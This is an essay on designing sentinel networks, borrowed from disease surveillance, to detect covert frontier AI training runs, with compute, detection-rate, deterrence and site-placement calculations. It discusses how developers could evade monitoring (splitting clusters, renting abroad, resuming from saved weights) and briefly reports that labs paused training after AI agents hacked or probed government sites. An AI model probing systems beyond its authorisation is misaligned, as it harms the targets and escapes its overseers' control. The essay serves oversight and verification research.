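# Designing sentinel networks to detect covert frontier AI training without watching everyone

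## What sentinel surveillance is, and what it would watch for in AI

Sentinel surveillance means watching a few chosen points closely to find disease, instead of trying to count every case. The points can be clinics, laboratories, herds, single animals or patches of woodland. *Criteria for selecting sentinel unit locations in a surveillance system* (Guillot, Bouchard and colleagues, 2022) defines sentinels as a limited part of a population that investigators measure repeatedly. The main alternative is universal case reporting, in which the law names a disease and every doctor or laboratory that finds a case must report it to a central registry.

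Lyme disease surveillance in Canada shows the difference. Doctors there must report human cases, and the yearly count rose from 144 in 2009 to nearly 3,000 in 2021. But these reports give a late warning, because each comes only after a tick has infected someone and the patient has fallen ill, seen a doctor and been diagnosed. So Canadian researchers set out to build a second system for detecting ticks at selected sites across the country.

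Participants at an influenza meeting accepted that systematic testing at a few sites could provide information as good as, or better than, testing many more samples from everywhere, according to the WHO's *Surveillance meeting Istanbul Summary report*. But sentinels also fail. Public health agencies have used chickens, horses and crows to warn early of West Nile virus, and Guillot and colleagues note that the animals sometimes gave no signal before the first people fell ill. Dogs are good indicators of Lyme disease risk where the disease is established, but poor ones where it is just arriving. And if officials look for ticks in unsuitable habitat, they will find none and may wrongly conclude that the whole region is safe.

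A regulator or treaty body could use this design to look for covert AI training runs, meaning runs above a set size (the compute threshold) that nobody has declared to the authority entitled to know about them. A sentinel source is any selected point or reporter likely to detect such a run early, such as a cloud provider or an employee.

### What a large training run needs

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Analysts measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform roughly 10¹⁵ of them per second. Because clusters mix different chips, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. For example, 5,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

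A cluster of that size running for 90 days at 40 percent of its top speed, a plausible efficiency, would perform 10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and servers, networking and cooling can roughly double that, so the site needs about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 12,000 American homes. At an illustrative two dollars per chip-hour, the computing costs $43 million. The operator also needs some of the few people who can keep thousands of chips working on one problem for three months.

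These are round numbers for a modest run. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief for policymakers, frontier training compute has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. At that pace, it grows sixteenfold in two years.

Each of these needs involves outsiders, who sell the chips, supply the electricity, lend the money or rent out the building. The staff also know at least part of what they are working on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board bases its case for monitoring compute on this physical side of AI. Inspectors can count chips, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, and one company, TSMC, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced chips.

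Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images and intelligence work can show the broad shape of a state's investment in computing and power, but do not reliably show what the chips are computing. A data center answering customers' questions can look the same from outside as one training a new model. They also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread training over several distant data centers with little loss of efficiency. The 14-megawatt site could then be split into ten sites of 1.4 megawatts, each far less conspicuous.

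*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared uses of computing and finding undeclared ones, for computing on the scale of thousands of chips over several months. For declared uses, an inspector knows the location and has the developer's statement, and tests whether the statement is true and whether the model follows the rules. For undeclared uses, the inspector must account for all the chip time in known data centers and then establish that there are no hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. A sentinel network is mainly a tool for finding undeclared uses, including undeclared runs inside known data centers.

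### How to score a detector

The terms epidemiologists use to describe how well a detector works also apply to detecting covert AI training. Suppose a network examines 10,000 large computing jobs in a year and ten of them are covert runs. The base rate, the share of examined jobs that are covert runs, is then 0.1 percent. Sensitivity is the share of covert runs that the network flags, so if it flags eight of the ten, sensitivity is 80 percent. Specificity is the share of lawful jobs that it does not flag. If specificity is 99 percent, the false-alarm rate is the remaining 1 percent, which produces about 100 false alarms among the 9,990 lawful jobs.

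The authority now holds 108 alarms, of which eight are real. The predictive value of an alarm, the probability that it points to a covert run, is 8 in 108, or about 7 percent. In general:

predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))]

The low base rate is the main reason most of the detector's alarms would be false. If only one job in 10,000 is covert, fewer than 1 percent of alarms would be right, compared with 97 percent if the same detector were used in a clinic where three in ten patients have influenza.

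### The argument for watching everyone

The most developed argument that a great enough danger could justify watching everything comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white and some gray, but none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have limited power to prevent crimes before they happen, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

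Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. The argument uses a thought experiment in which anyone could build one from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would fail because someone would leak or rediscover the method, and the materials would be too common to ration. Deterrence would not stop people who do not care about punishment. Bostrom finds it plausible that they number more than one in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. The only remaining option would be to intercept every attempt during its preparation, which requires a state to be able to see what everybody is doing.

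Bostrom describes such a system, the "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the feed, and officers review whatever looks suspicious. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, which is a predictive value of just under 1 percent. One argument for building the system before the danger is proven is that construction would take years, while the dangerous discovery might give only days of warning.

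Bostrom grants that such surveillance could protect despots and stifle unpopular beliefs, and he takes no position on whether the world should, on balance, build it. He also allows for narrower measures where the dangerous ingredients are scarce. For example, a few closely monitored providers could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that nobody else would need a machine.

Frontier training currently looks much more like DNA synthesis under that arrangement than like glass and batteries. This suggests an alternative to surveillance of the general population. The hypothesis, still to be tested, is that a limited set of well-chosen sources can find covert runs often enough and early enough, as long as dangerous training needs resources that only a few actors can assemble. It fails if the sources miss too much. It also weakens if the computing needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, because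 the ingredients then start to resemble Bostrom's glass and batteries.

Even if a government watched all its citizens, part of the AI problem would remain unsolved, because the government could still hide its own training run from its rivals. Bostrom lists AI among the technologies that might give states strong incentives to act destructively, and he doubts that domestic surveillance would help much in such cases.

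### Where the comparison with disease holds, and where it fails

The design borrowed from disease surveillance suits AI in several ways. Neither disease nor large-scale training occurs evenly across a territory, so it makes sense to look where the event is likely. Both have precursors that watchers can see before the harm, such as ticks before patients, or chip deliveries and power connections before a finished model. In both, a badly placed sentinel gives false reassurance. AI training is in some ways easier to trace than disease, because every advanced chip has a manufacturer and a first buyer, and a training run has employees who can talk.

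The differences are more serious. First, developers deliberately hide covert runs, whereas sick people mostly want to be diagnosed and ticks don't try to avoid being sampled. A developer who learns which cloud providers report will use another one, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board already lists renting data center capacity in a different jurisdiction as a way around some hardware checks. A source that performed well last year may therefore perform badly this year because developers have learned to avoid it.

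A training run also does not spread. Contagion gives a weak detector more chances to catch an outbreak. If a network has a 10 percent chance of catching any single case, and an outbreak grows to 30 cases with independent chances of detection, the probability of missing all of them is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 percent. With a single run, the probability of a miss stays at 90 percent. A run does leave several kinds of trace, so the designer can recover some of those extra chances by watching chips, power and people together, but only to the extent that the traces do not all vanish at once. After the run ends, a file of weights remains, which its owner can copy.

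Covert runs may also be very rare. Researchers can check a tick network against Canada's thousands of Lyme cases, but a network for covert runs would start with few or no confirmed cases. Its designers would have to estimate its sensitivity from drills and from reasoning about what an evader would do. Rarity also means that even a low false-alarm rate could produce more false alarms than real detections.

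The hardest difference from disease surveillance is that a state may be behind the run. Governments have concealed outbreaks too, but ordinarily the health ministry pays for disease surveillance and wants to know what it finds. A state that sponsors a covert run can order the utility, the cloud provider and the staff to keep quiet. This is a shared failure, in which one cause silences several sources at once, so three sources do not always give three independent chances of detection. Baker and colleagues want verification to work even against states determined to conceal a violation, and they consider the effectiveness of whistleblower programs unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

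### Pauses that outsiders cannot check

Detecting hidden training would be useful even without a treaty. In 2026 the leading American developers began to announce pauses, and the public has had to take their word for them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported at the start of September that Anthropic and OpenAI had temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Later that month OpenAI stopped training its latest models, its second halt in three months. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story, relies on the company's statement for the pause and places the decision hours after a disclosure on September 25. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which described the company's safeguards in November, is also its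 own account. An outsider would need another source to confirm that the training had stopped.

Anthropic's delay is a similar case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed that the company had put off pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. He gave the period as November to January and the purpose as improving alignment and the security of the weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers the news from the same essay. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, who might well notice a run that was not supposed to happen. This is much better than nothing, but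 it depends on the company's invitation.

There is no particular reason to think that either company lied. Still, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) identifies the lack of trust in the industry as the critical barrier to overseeing it, and companies have a clear incentive to lie. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The problem is worse between countries. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an agreement with China. Neither government could rely on the other's public statements for such an agreement.

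A training run during a voluntary pause would break a promise rather than a law, so it would count as covert only if the developer also had a duty to declare it. Detecting it would be much the same task, though, and these episodes suggest how quickly a network would need to work. If it took three months to notice a training run, it could not check a six-week delay while the delay was still in effect.

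## Deciding what must be detected, how soon and how surely

A network that could check a six-week pause would look very different from one that enforces a treaty for many years. So before choosing sentinels, the designer has to decide the smallest training run the network must catch, how quickly, and with what probability. People who plan surveillance for new diseases face similar choices. They can't promise to find the first infected plant or animal, but they can calculate how far an infection will probably have spread by the time someone finds it.

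### How far an infection spreads before anyone finds it

Mastin, van den Bosch and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the hidden costs of imperfect detection for early detection surveillance*, give a formula for the case where inspectors take samples at regular intervals while an infection grows exponentially. With a probability of x percent, the share of hosts infected at first detection will be no higher than:

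qₓ = −ln(1 − x/100) × r × e^(rλ) ÷ (Se × N/Δ)

Inspectors examine N hosts every Δ days, or N/Δ per day. Se is the test's sensitivity. The growth rate, r, is the number of new infections that each infected host causes per day. The detection lag, λ, is the number of days before a new infection becomes detectable, and e^(rλ) is the factor by which the infection grows in that time. The logarithm at the front increases with the certainty required. It is about 0.7 for a probability of 50 percent, 3.0 for 95 percent and 4.6 for 99 percent.

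Mastin and colleagues apply their method to *Phytophthora ramorum*, which attacks rhododendrons and larches in the UK. For visual inspection of rhododendrons, they put r at 0.0033 per day, the lag at 14 days and sensitivity at 65 percent. If inspectors look at 100 shrubs every 28 days, or 3.57 a day, the result for 95 percent certainty is 3.0 × 0.0033 × 1.047 ÷ (0.65 × 3.57), or 0.0045. They can be 95 percent confident of finding the disease before it infects more than about 0.45 percent of the shrubs.

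A rapid field test cuts the lag to 3 days, but it costs £16 per shrub instead of £10 and recognizes only 53 percent of infected shrubs. On the same budget, the figure rises to 0.84 percent, so the rapid test gives a later warning overall even though it works earlier on each shrub. The disease spreads so slowly that an 11-day head start lowers the figure by only about 4 percent. The head start would make up for the test's drawbacks if the disease spread about 18 times as fast.

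### Computing accumulates steadily

A training run has no equivalent of r, because a cluster of fixed size performs the same number of operations every day. The harm done before detection is the computing already completed.

Let F be the FLOP that the cluster performs per month, and let h be the hazard, the monthly rate at which the network finds runs that it has not yet found. The probability that a run is still hidden after t months is then e^(−ht). If a source needs λ months before it can notice anything at all, then with x percent probability the computing done by first detection will be no more than:

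Cₓ = F × [λ − ln(1 − x/100) ÷ h]

The lag is now added, whereas in the disease formula it was a multiplier. A month's delay gives the run one more month of computing, whether the delay comes early or late. This makes slow but reliable sources more useful here, up to a point. However, a training run does not spread, so it is no more conspicuous in its fourth month than in its first. Since h does not rise as the run continues, the network has to be designed to keep it high.

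### How large a run to catch

Nuclear inspectors also had to choose a size. The safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms for highly enriched uranium. Planners then set targets such as the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period, which combines the designer's three numbers of size, time and probability.

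AI has no agreed significant quantity. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements or their verification. Four of them would forbid training above a set size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The lowest limit comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They would also require approval and monitoring above 10²² FLOP. They are cautious because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. But DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model already public in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the 10²⁴ limit would forbid runs that many organizations can manage.

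Unlike the 8-kilogram figure for plutonium, a limit on FLOP becomes outdated, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less computing each year. The standard historical estimate is that the computing needed falls threefold per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the recent yearly fall at between 16-fold and 60-fold. The research group Epoch AI considers a several-fold yearly fall well supported and a tenfold one possible, but calls the existing estimates very uncertain.

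If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, in a year it would take about 3 × 10²⁵ at the threefold rate, or 6 × 10²⁴ at the 16-fold rate. The MIRI figure is for catching up with capabilities that somebody has already reached, which is easier than reaching them first, but a covert developer following the public frontier may only need to catch up. The designer should therefore set a schedule for lowering the size of training run the network must detect, or at least a date for reviewing it. The calculations below use 10²⁶ FLOP, and the number of chips and the power scale in proportion to that figure.

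### How long a covert run can last

The IAEA decides how often to inspect nuclear material based on how long a violator would need to turn it into weapon components. That takes 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors can check the uranium less often. American supporters of the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, used a similar standard. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* describes the aim as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

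For AI, the natural deadline for detection is the end of the training run. But a patient developer could use a few chips for many years, so the designer needs an upper limit on how long a run can sensibly last. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) derived one in *The longest training run* from the disadvantage of starting too early.

Suppose a developer wants the most computing per dollar by some deadline, and the computing that a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. A run that starts at time S and ends at deadline D yields computing proportional to e^(gS) × (D − S). Starting later gives the developer better chips, which raises the yield at rate g, but it also shortens the run, which lowers the yield at rate 1/(D − S). The yield peaks when these rates are equal, which happens when the run lasts 1/g years. A longer run would yield more if it started later on better hardware.

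Algorithms and budgets grow as well, and waiting captures those gains too. The longest run worth starting is then:

T = 1 ÷ (g_hardware + g_algorithms + g_spending)

Each g is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for algorithms and 3.5 for spending. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or about 4.5 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a higher hardware factor of 1.49, which shortens T to 4.4 months.

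An earlier Epoch AI analysis supports a longer window of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It leaves out spending growth because developers can probably add newly bought chips during a run and so needn't wait for a larger budget. A covert developer with a fixed stock of chips has no growing budget to wait for either, so 8.6 months may be the better guess at how long a hidden run would last. The 4.5-month figure is more demanding because it gives the network less time to detect a run.

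A strict treaty would slow progress and lengthen the window. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose restricts both training and research on algorithms, and forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. For a regime like this, Parshall assumes yearly growth of 6 percent in hardware, 50 percent in algorithms and 3 percent in spending, which makes T about 740 days. If the research restrictions failed and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, T would fall to about 300 days.

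Developers who rent chips may train for less time than the model predicts. Sevilla and colleagues point out that a developer who rents a small fraction of the available chips has reason to wait as long as possible and then train very briefly on a large number of them. A covert run on rented chips could therefore finish within weeks.

A sentinel network can sometimes detect a project before training begins. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so a network that detects the construction has much longer to investigate. This doesn't help if the developer already has a building full of chips.

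### The rate of detection, and why speed costs visibility

If the detection hazard is a constant h per month, the probability of catching a run within T months is 1 − e^(−hT). A 95 percent probability requires h = 3.0 ÷ T, which is 0.67 per month for 4.5 months and 0.125 per month for the 740-day window, rounded to 24 months.

The same window also determines the number of chips needed. Parshall assumes that an H100 has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second, runs at 40 percent efficiency, and draws about 1.6 kilowatts at the electricity meter, including cooling. That speed is for 8-bit numbers and is about twice the 10¹⁵ given earlier, which is for more precise 16-bit numbers. A developer who needs 16-bit precision must therefore double the chips and power given below.

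| Length of a 10²⁶ FLOP run | Hazard needed per month for 95% detection | Chance of catching it in any one month | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.0 | 95% | 48,000 | 77 MW |
| 4.5 months | 0.67 | 49% | 10,700 | 17 MW |
| 8.6 months | 0.35 | 29% | 5,600 | 9 MW |
| 24 months | 0.125 | 12% | 2,000 | 3 MW |

A developer who trains faster gives the network less time to detect the run but needs a much bigger site. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centers at roughly 10 megawatts. The 17-megawatt site is above that size, and the 3-megawatt site is well below it.

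Whether the designer should worry more about the 24-month run or the 4.5-month run depends on how h changes with the number of chips. If h is proportional to that number, the overall chance of catching either run is the same, because the slower one lasts about 5.3 times as long but needs about 5.3 times fewer chips. Real sources are unlikely to be equally good at catching both. Satellites are less likely to catch the slow, small run, but employees are probably more likely to expose it. A run needs capable engineers at either size, and the slow one gives them two years to talk.

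A network designed only to catch slow training runs would miss many fast ones. If its hazard stayed at 0.125, it would catch 43 percent of 4.5-month runs. IAEA inspectors face the same problem, and they plan for both "abrupt diversion", in which a state takes a significant quantity of nuclear material at once, and "protracted diversion", in which it takes small amounts that add up. An AI authority could likewise set one detection target for large, fast runs and another for small, slow ones.

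The authority also needs time to act. If it takes a month to confirm an alarm and stop the run, the network has only 3.5 months of the shorter window left to detect it, and the required hazard rises from 0.67 to 0.86. Over 24 months, the same delay raises it only from 0.125 to 0.13. So when runs are short, the authority may gain as much by investigating faster as by finding better sources.

### How sure the network must be

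A network can also work by discouraging covert runs in the first place. Let P be the probability of being caught. A developer who gets away with it receives the gain, and one who is caught pays the penalty, so the expected value of cheating is (1 − P) × gain − P × penalty. Parshall, drawing on the theory of inspections, concludes that a rational developer will cheat only if this is positive. Deterrence therefore requires:

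P ≥ gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

If the gain and the penalty are equal, a 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter. At 95 percent, the network deters anyone whose gain is up to 19 times the penalty. Deterrence may be harder than these figures imply, because the condition rests on several assumptions that history gives some reason to doubt.

It assumes that detection leads to punishment. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who doesn't expect the consequences to outweigh the gains. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, gave many reasons why those consequences might not come. Countries that a violation doesn't threaten have little interest in punishing it, and may find it more convenient to dispute the evidence. But Roberts also reports that the American negotiator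 Robert Gallucci credited sanctions with helping to sway North Korea in the 1990s, though the country tested a nuclear device in 2006.

Suppose only half of detected violators pay the penalty and the others keep their gain. A 95 percent chance of detection then means only a 47.5 percent chance of punishment, which deters only those whose gain is less than about nine-tenths of the penalty. Making punishment more certain would help much more than raising detection to 99 percent, which would add only two percentage points to the chance of punishment.

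The condition also assumes that a developer who is caught loses the gain. But developers can save a model's weights partway through training and, as Sevilla and colleagues note, resume the run on other hardware. If an authority shuts a site after 80 percent of the training but doesn't secure the weights, the developer has only a fifth of the run left to finish elsewhere. If the only consequence is that everyone else resumes training too, the violator may be no worse off than without an agreement. Iklé, whom Roberts quotes, summed up this outlook as "heads you lose, tails we're even". In that case the penalty in the formula is zero, and P would have to be 100 percent.

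Deterrence also depends on the violator's judgment. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones, and Roberts observes that some states have signed arms control agreements intending to cheat. Even a careful government would struggle to estimate P for a new network with no record of catching anyone. Its own estimate of P is what deters it, so a network with excellent but secret sources may deter few violators even if it catches many. Publishing the results of test exercises would help, but it could show evaders which sources to avoid. A government that expects a frontier model to bring decisive military power may also value that gain so highly that no realistic penalty would outweigh it.

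For these reasons the target should reflect how many attempts the network might face, as well as deterrence. If ten developers each try once and the network has an independent 95 percent chance of catching each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40 percent. At 99 percent, it falls to about 10 percent. The higher target requires a hazard of 1.02 per month over the short window, about 1.5 times the 0.67 needed for 95 percent. For random physical inspections, Parshall finds that raising the target from 95 to 99 percent takes about 1.4 times as many visits, while relaxing it to 90 percent would cut them by a factor of only 1.25. Parshall regards the choice as largely political, but these differences in effort suggest starting at 95 percent and going higher where a single success would be disastrous.

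## Choosing where to watch

Many disease networks were built from whichever sites were easiest to recruit. In 2007 the health department of Iowa, a US state of about three million people, tracked influenza through 19 volunteer clinics and laboratories. A network that must catch 95 percent of covert training runs within a few months can't rely on whoever volunteers, so its designer needs rules for choosing sources. Epidemiologists have three main rules, which can lead to different choices on the same map.

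### Three placement rules on one map

In a hypothetical example, five towns lie along a straight road. The health agency can afford two sentinel clinics, and each clinic treats patients from up to 25 kilometers away.

| Town | Position on the road | People | People within 25 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 km | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| B | 20 km | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| C | 40 km | 35,000 | 50,000 |
| D | 70 km | 25,000 | 25,000 |
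| E | 100 km | 15,000 | 15,000 |

Maximal coverage means choosing the sites that put the most people within reach of a clinic. The best pair is B and D, which together reach 85,000 of the 100,000 people. The two largest towns, C and D, reach only 75,000, because C is too far from A. Real maps have too many combinations to try them all, so planners use a "greedy" shortcut. They take the best single site, then keep adding the site that reaches the most people not yet covered, which here gives B and then D. The shortcut always achieves at least 63 percent of the best possible coverage.

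With the K-median method, planners drop the 25-kilometer limit and minimize the total distance between people and their nearest clinic. This favors C and D, which gives an average distance of 11.5 kilometers, compared with 13.5 for B and D. Everyone counts as covered, although the people of A live 40 kilometers from a clinic.

The third rule is to watch likely points of entry. If the disease arrives by ship and the only port is at E, E should have a clinic, even though few people live there.

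For a covert run, distance corresponds to the delay before a source could notice the run, and the 25-kilometer limit corresponds to the detection window. K-median would minimize the average delay, while maximal coverage would maximize the number of runs that some source could notice in time. Maximal coverage fits the task better, because K-median would count cutting a delay from twelve months to six as a big improvement even though that wouldn't help catch a run that finishes in 4.5 months. The points of entry are wherever a covert project first obtains something it needs, such as chips or a new power connection.

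### What better placement gains

Fairchild, Polgreen and colleagues tested the first two rules on the Iowa network in *How many suffice?* (2013). They used two million insurance billing records from eight influenza seasons to model which clinic each patient would visit. The 19 volunteer sites would have seen 24.2 percent of cases. Nineteen sites chosen for maximal coverage would have seen 28.5 percent, and 19 random ones 13.7 percent on average. Seventeen well-chosen sites would have matched the volunteers. K-median did slightly worse than the volunteers, at 22.2 percent, but better on a smaller set of records with a direct diagnosis of influenza.

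Tracking when the epidemic rose and fell took far fewer sites. With two well-placed sites, the correlation with the true curve was 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. (The paper gives both 6 and 11 as the number of sites needed to equal the volunteers on timing.) So few sites would not be enough for AI. Influenza reaches the whole state, so a few clinics anywhere will detect the wave, but a covert training run may happen only once and in one place. A network that covers 28.5 percent of cases would have a 71.5 percent chance of missing it.

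Placement matters more when trouble starts in predictable places. England and Wales have over 50,000 apiaries, and inspectors regularly visit 131 of them to look for foreign pests and diseases. The 131 are spread fairly evenly, which balances the inspectors' workloads. *Efficient use of sentinel sites* (Keeling, Datta and colleagues, 2017) simulated invasions that began near bee importers, honey packers, ports and other places where pests might arrive. The existing layout did no better than 131 apiaries picked at random. A layout concentrated around the risky places, many of them in London and the southeast, did as well as about 500 random ones.

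This nearly fourfold gain is partly due to the test's design, since the simulated outbreaks started near the same risk points that guided the placement. An authority that guessed wrong about the entry points would gain much less. The study also found that in the best layouts, each sentinel was the nearest one to roughly the same expected amount of infection. As a rule of thumb, an AI authority should likewise divide its staff in proportion to the covert runs it expects in each region, rather than repeat the beekeeping network's mistake by giving every region the same number of analysts.

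Putting every sentinel at the riskiest points can also be a mistake. Mastin, Gottwald and colleagues (2020), in *Optimising risk-based surveillance for early detection of invasive plant pathogens*, simulated the spread of citrus greening, a bacterial disease, through Florida and searched for the best set of sites to inspect. Neighboring groves tend to be infected in the same outbreaks, so inspecting a second grove next door adds little. Inspecting a less risky grove far away can add more, because it detects outbreaks that the first inspection would miss. More conventional ways of choosing sites needed 2 to 13 times as many sites to reach the same probability of detection. But when the inspectors' test was poor, the best plan concentrated inspections on a few hot spots where infection was most likely.

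If one government order can stop two cloud providers in the same country from reporting, monitoring the second adds little protection against a covert training run by that government, however many customers the second provider has. A smaller provider in another country might add more.

*Efficient sentinel surveillance strategies for preventing epidemics on networks* (Colman, Holme and colleagues, 2019) found a similar trade-off in simulated outbreaks on contact networks. Placing sentinels on hubs worked best when a few points had far more connections than the rest, while placing one in each cluster worked better when the network was divided into separate clusters. The AI supply chain has both features. A handful of firms make the advanced chips, which favors watching those firms, but data centers and utilities answer to separate national governments, which favors having at least one source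 in every country that could host a training run.

That guarantee may reduce coverage only slightly. Brazil monitors influenza in 199 of its 5,570 municipalities. In *Balancing Human Mobility and Health Care Coverage in Sentinel Surveillance*, Oliveira, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2025) kept the number at 199 but used a computer program to choose the municipalities. The program had to include at least one in each of the country's 34 Indigenous health districts, and otherwise maximized coverage of the routes along which travelers would probably carry a disease. The new network replaced 108 of the 199 municipalities. Coverage of the routes rose from 52.4 to 69.2 percent, and nine districts that had no sentinel gained one. An earlier design based on travel alone had reached 70 percent, so including every district lowered coverage by less than one percentage point. The study did not simulate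 how much sooner the new network would find an outbreak.

For AI, having at least one source in every country matters even where covert runs seem unlikely, because covert developers could be drawn to a country without one. Influenza surveillance in Brazil doesn't have this problem, since leaving a district uncovered doesn't attract the virus.

### Adding a source that reacts sooner

A designer can sometimes add new points to watch instead of choosing among existing ones. *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees, takes an average of 452 days to produce visible symptoms in an olive tree but only 49 in a Madagascan periwinkle. In *Using 'sentinel' plants to improve early detection of invasive plant pathogens* (2023), Lovell-Read, Parnell and colleagues simulated a grove of 1,000 olive trees with periwinkles planted among them. When inspectors checked 25 plants every 150 days,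 adding 50 periwinkles cut the number of infected olive trees at the time of discovery by 54 percent. Adding 200 cut it by only 39 percent, because the periwinkles also spread the bacterium.

The gains were smaller where inspections were already intensive. When inspectors checked 50 plants every 30 days and the grove had 50 periwinkles, the best plan was to include 17 periwinkles in each round, which reduced infection at discovery by 16 percent. Including more meant rechecking periwinkles that had looked healthy a month before, which added little information.

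An AI authority could add a fast-reacting source of its own, for example by licensing a chip reseller that reports every unusual order. It would have the periwinkle's drawback, since any chips the reseller sold would help the projects it is supposed to expose. As with the plants, such a source is most useful where existing monitoring is limited.

### Ranking the points in the AI supply chain

A covert training run may involve chip makers and sellers, cloud providers, data center builders and suppliers, electricity utilities, and a research team. The network's designer can compare these groups by how many covert runs must involve them, how early they would know about a run, and how few of them there are to watch.

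In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) favor tracking chips from the factory over searching for data centers. They count fewer than 20 plants that matter for making AI chips, compared with about 500 data centers above 10 megawatts, and two more years of construction have probably added to the data centers. At the time, over 80 percent of data center power went to work other than AI, so a search would mostly find irrelevant sites. A state could also split 100,000 H100s among 20 sites, each using about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state would do this even if it made the training run 30 percent more expensive.

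The three criteria need to be combined carefully, because a candidate with top marks on two of them is still a poor choice if hardly any covert run would pass through it. Borges, Coutinho and colleagues (2025), in *An integrated framework for modelling respiratory disease transmission and designing surveillance networks*, dealt with a similar problem when ranking places in the Brazilian state of Bahia. They scored each place on its population, its position on travel routes and the infections it was likely to export. Their "sentinel index" is the geometric mean of these three scores (the cube root of their product), so one very low score pulls the index down sharply.

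The table applies the same formula to AI. The scores, out of 10, are rough judgments meant to illustrate the method. A real authority would need to replace them with its own estimates.

| Candidate | Runs that must pass through it | How early it would know | How few there are | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | 9 | 9 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Research teams | 10 | 7 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Chip sellers and resellers | 7 | 8 | 4 | 6.1 |
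| Electricity utilities | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Cloud providers | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.6 |
| Builders and suppliers of data centers | 5 | 8 | 2 | 4.3 |

Chip makers rank first because nearly every large run needs their products, which ship before training can start. Research teams score 10 for the share of runs that must pass through them, since every run needs people, but there are many teams and a state can assemble a new one in secret. Utilities hear about a large new site long before it opens, but a small site can use an old factory's grid connection or generate its own power. A developer with its own chips can avoid cloud providers, and a provider may first hear of a run when the customer books the machines. Builders learn of a project early, but there are many of them, and a developer that already has a suitable building doesn't need one.

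The gaps between the bottom three are too small to mean much, but the chip makers' lead is more robust. If half of all covert runs used chips sold before monitoring began, the chip makers' coverage score would drop from 9 to 4.5 and their index to 7.4, which would still put them first.

A source with a high index may still know little. A chip maker can name the first buyer of a chip but usually does not know what the chip is computing two years later. Likewise, the number of runs that pass through cloud providers does not show how much those providers can see of their customers' work.

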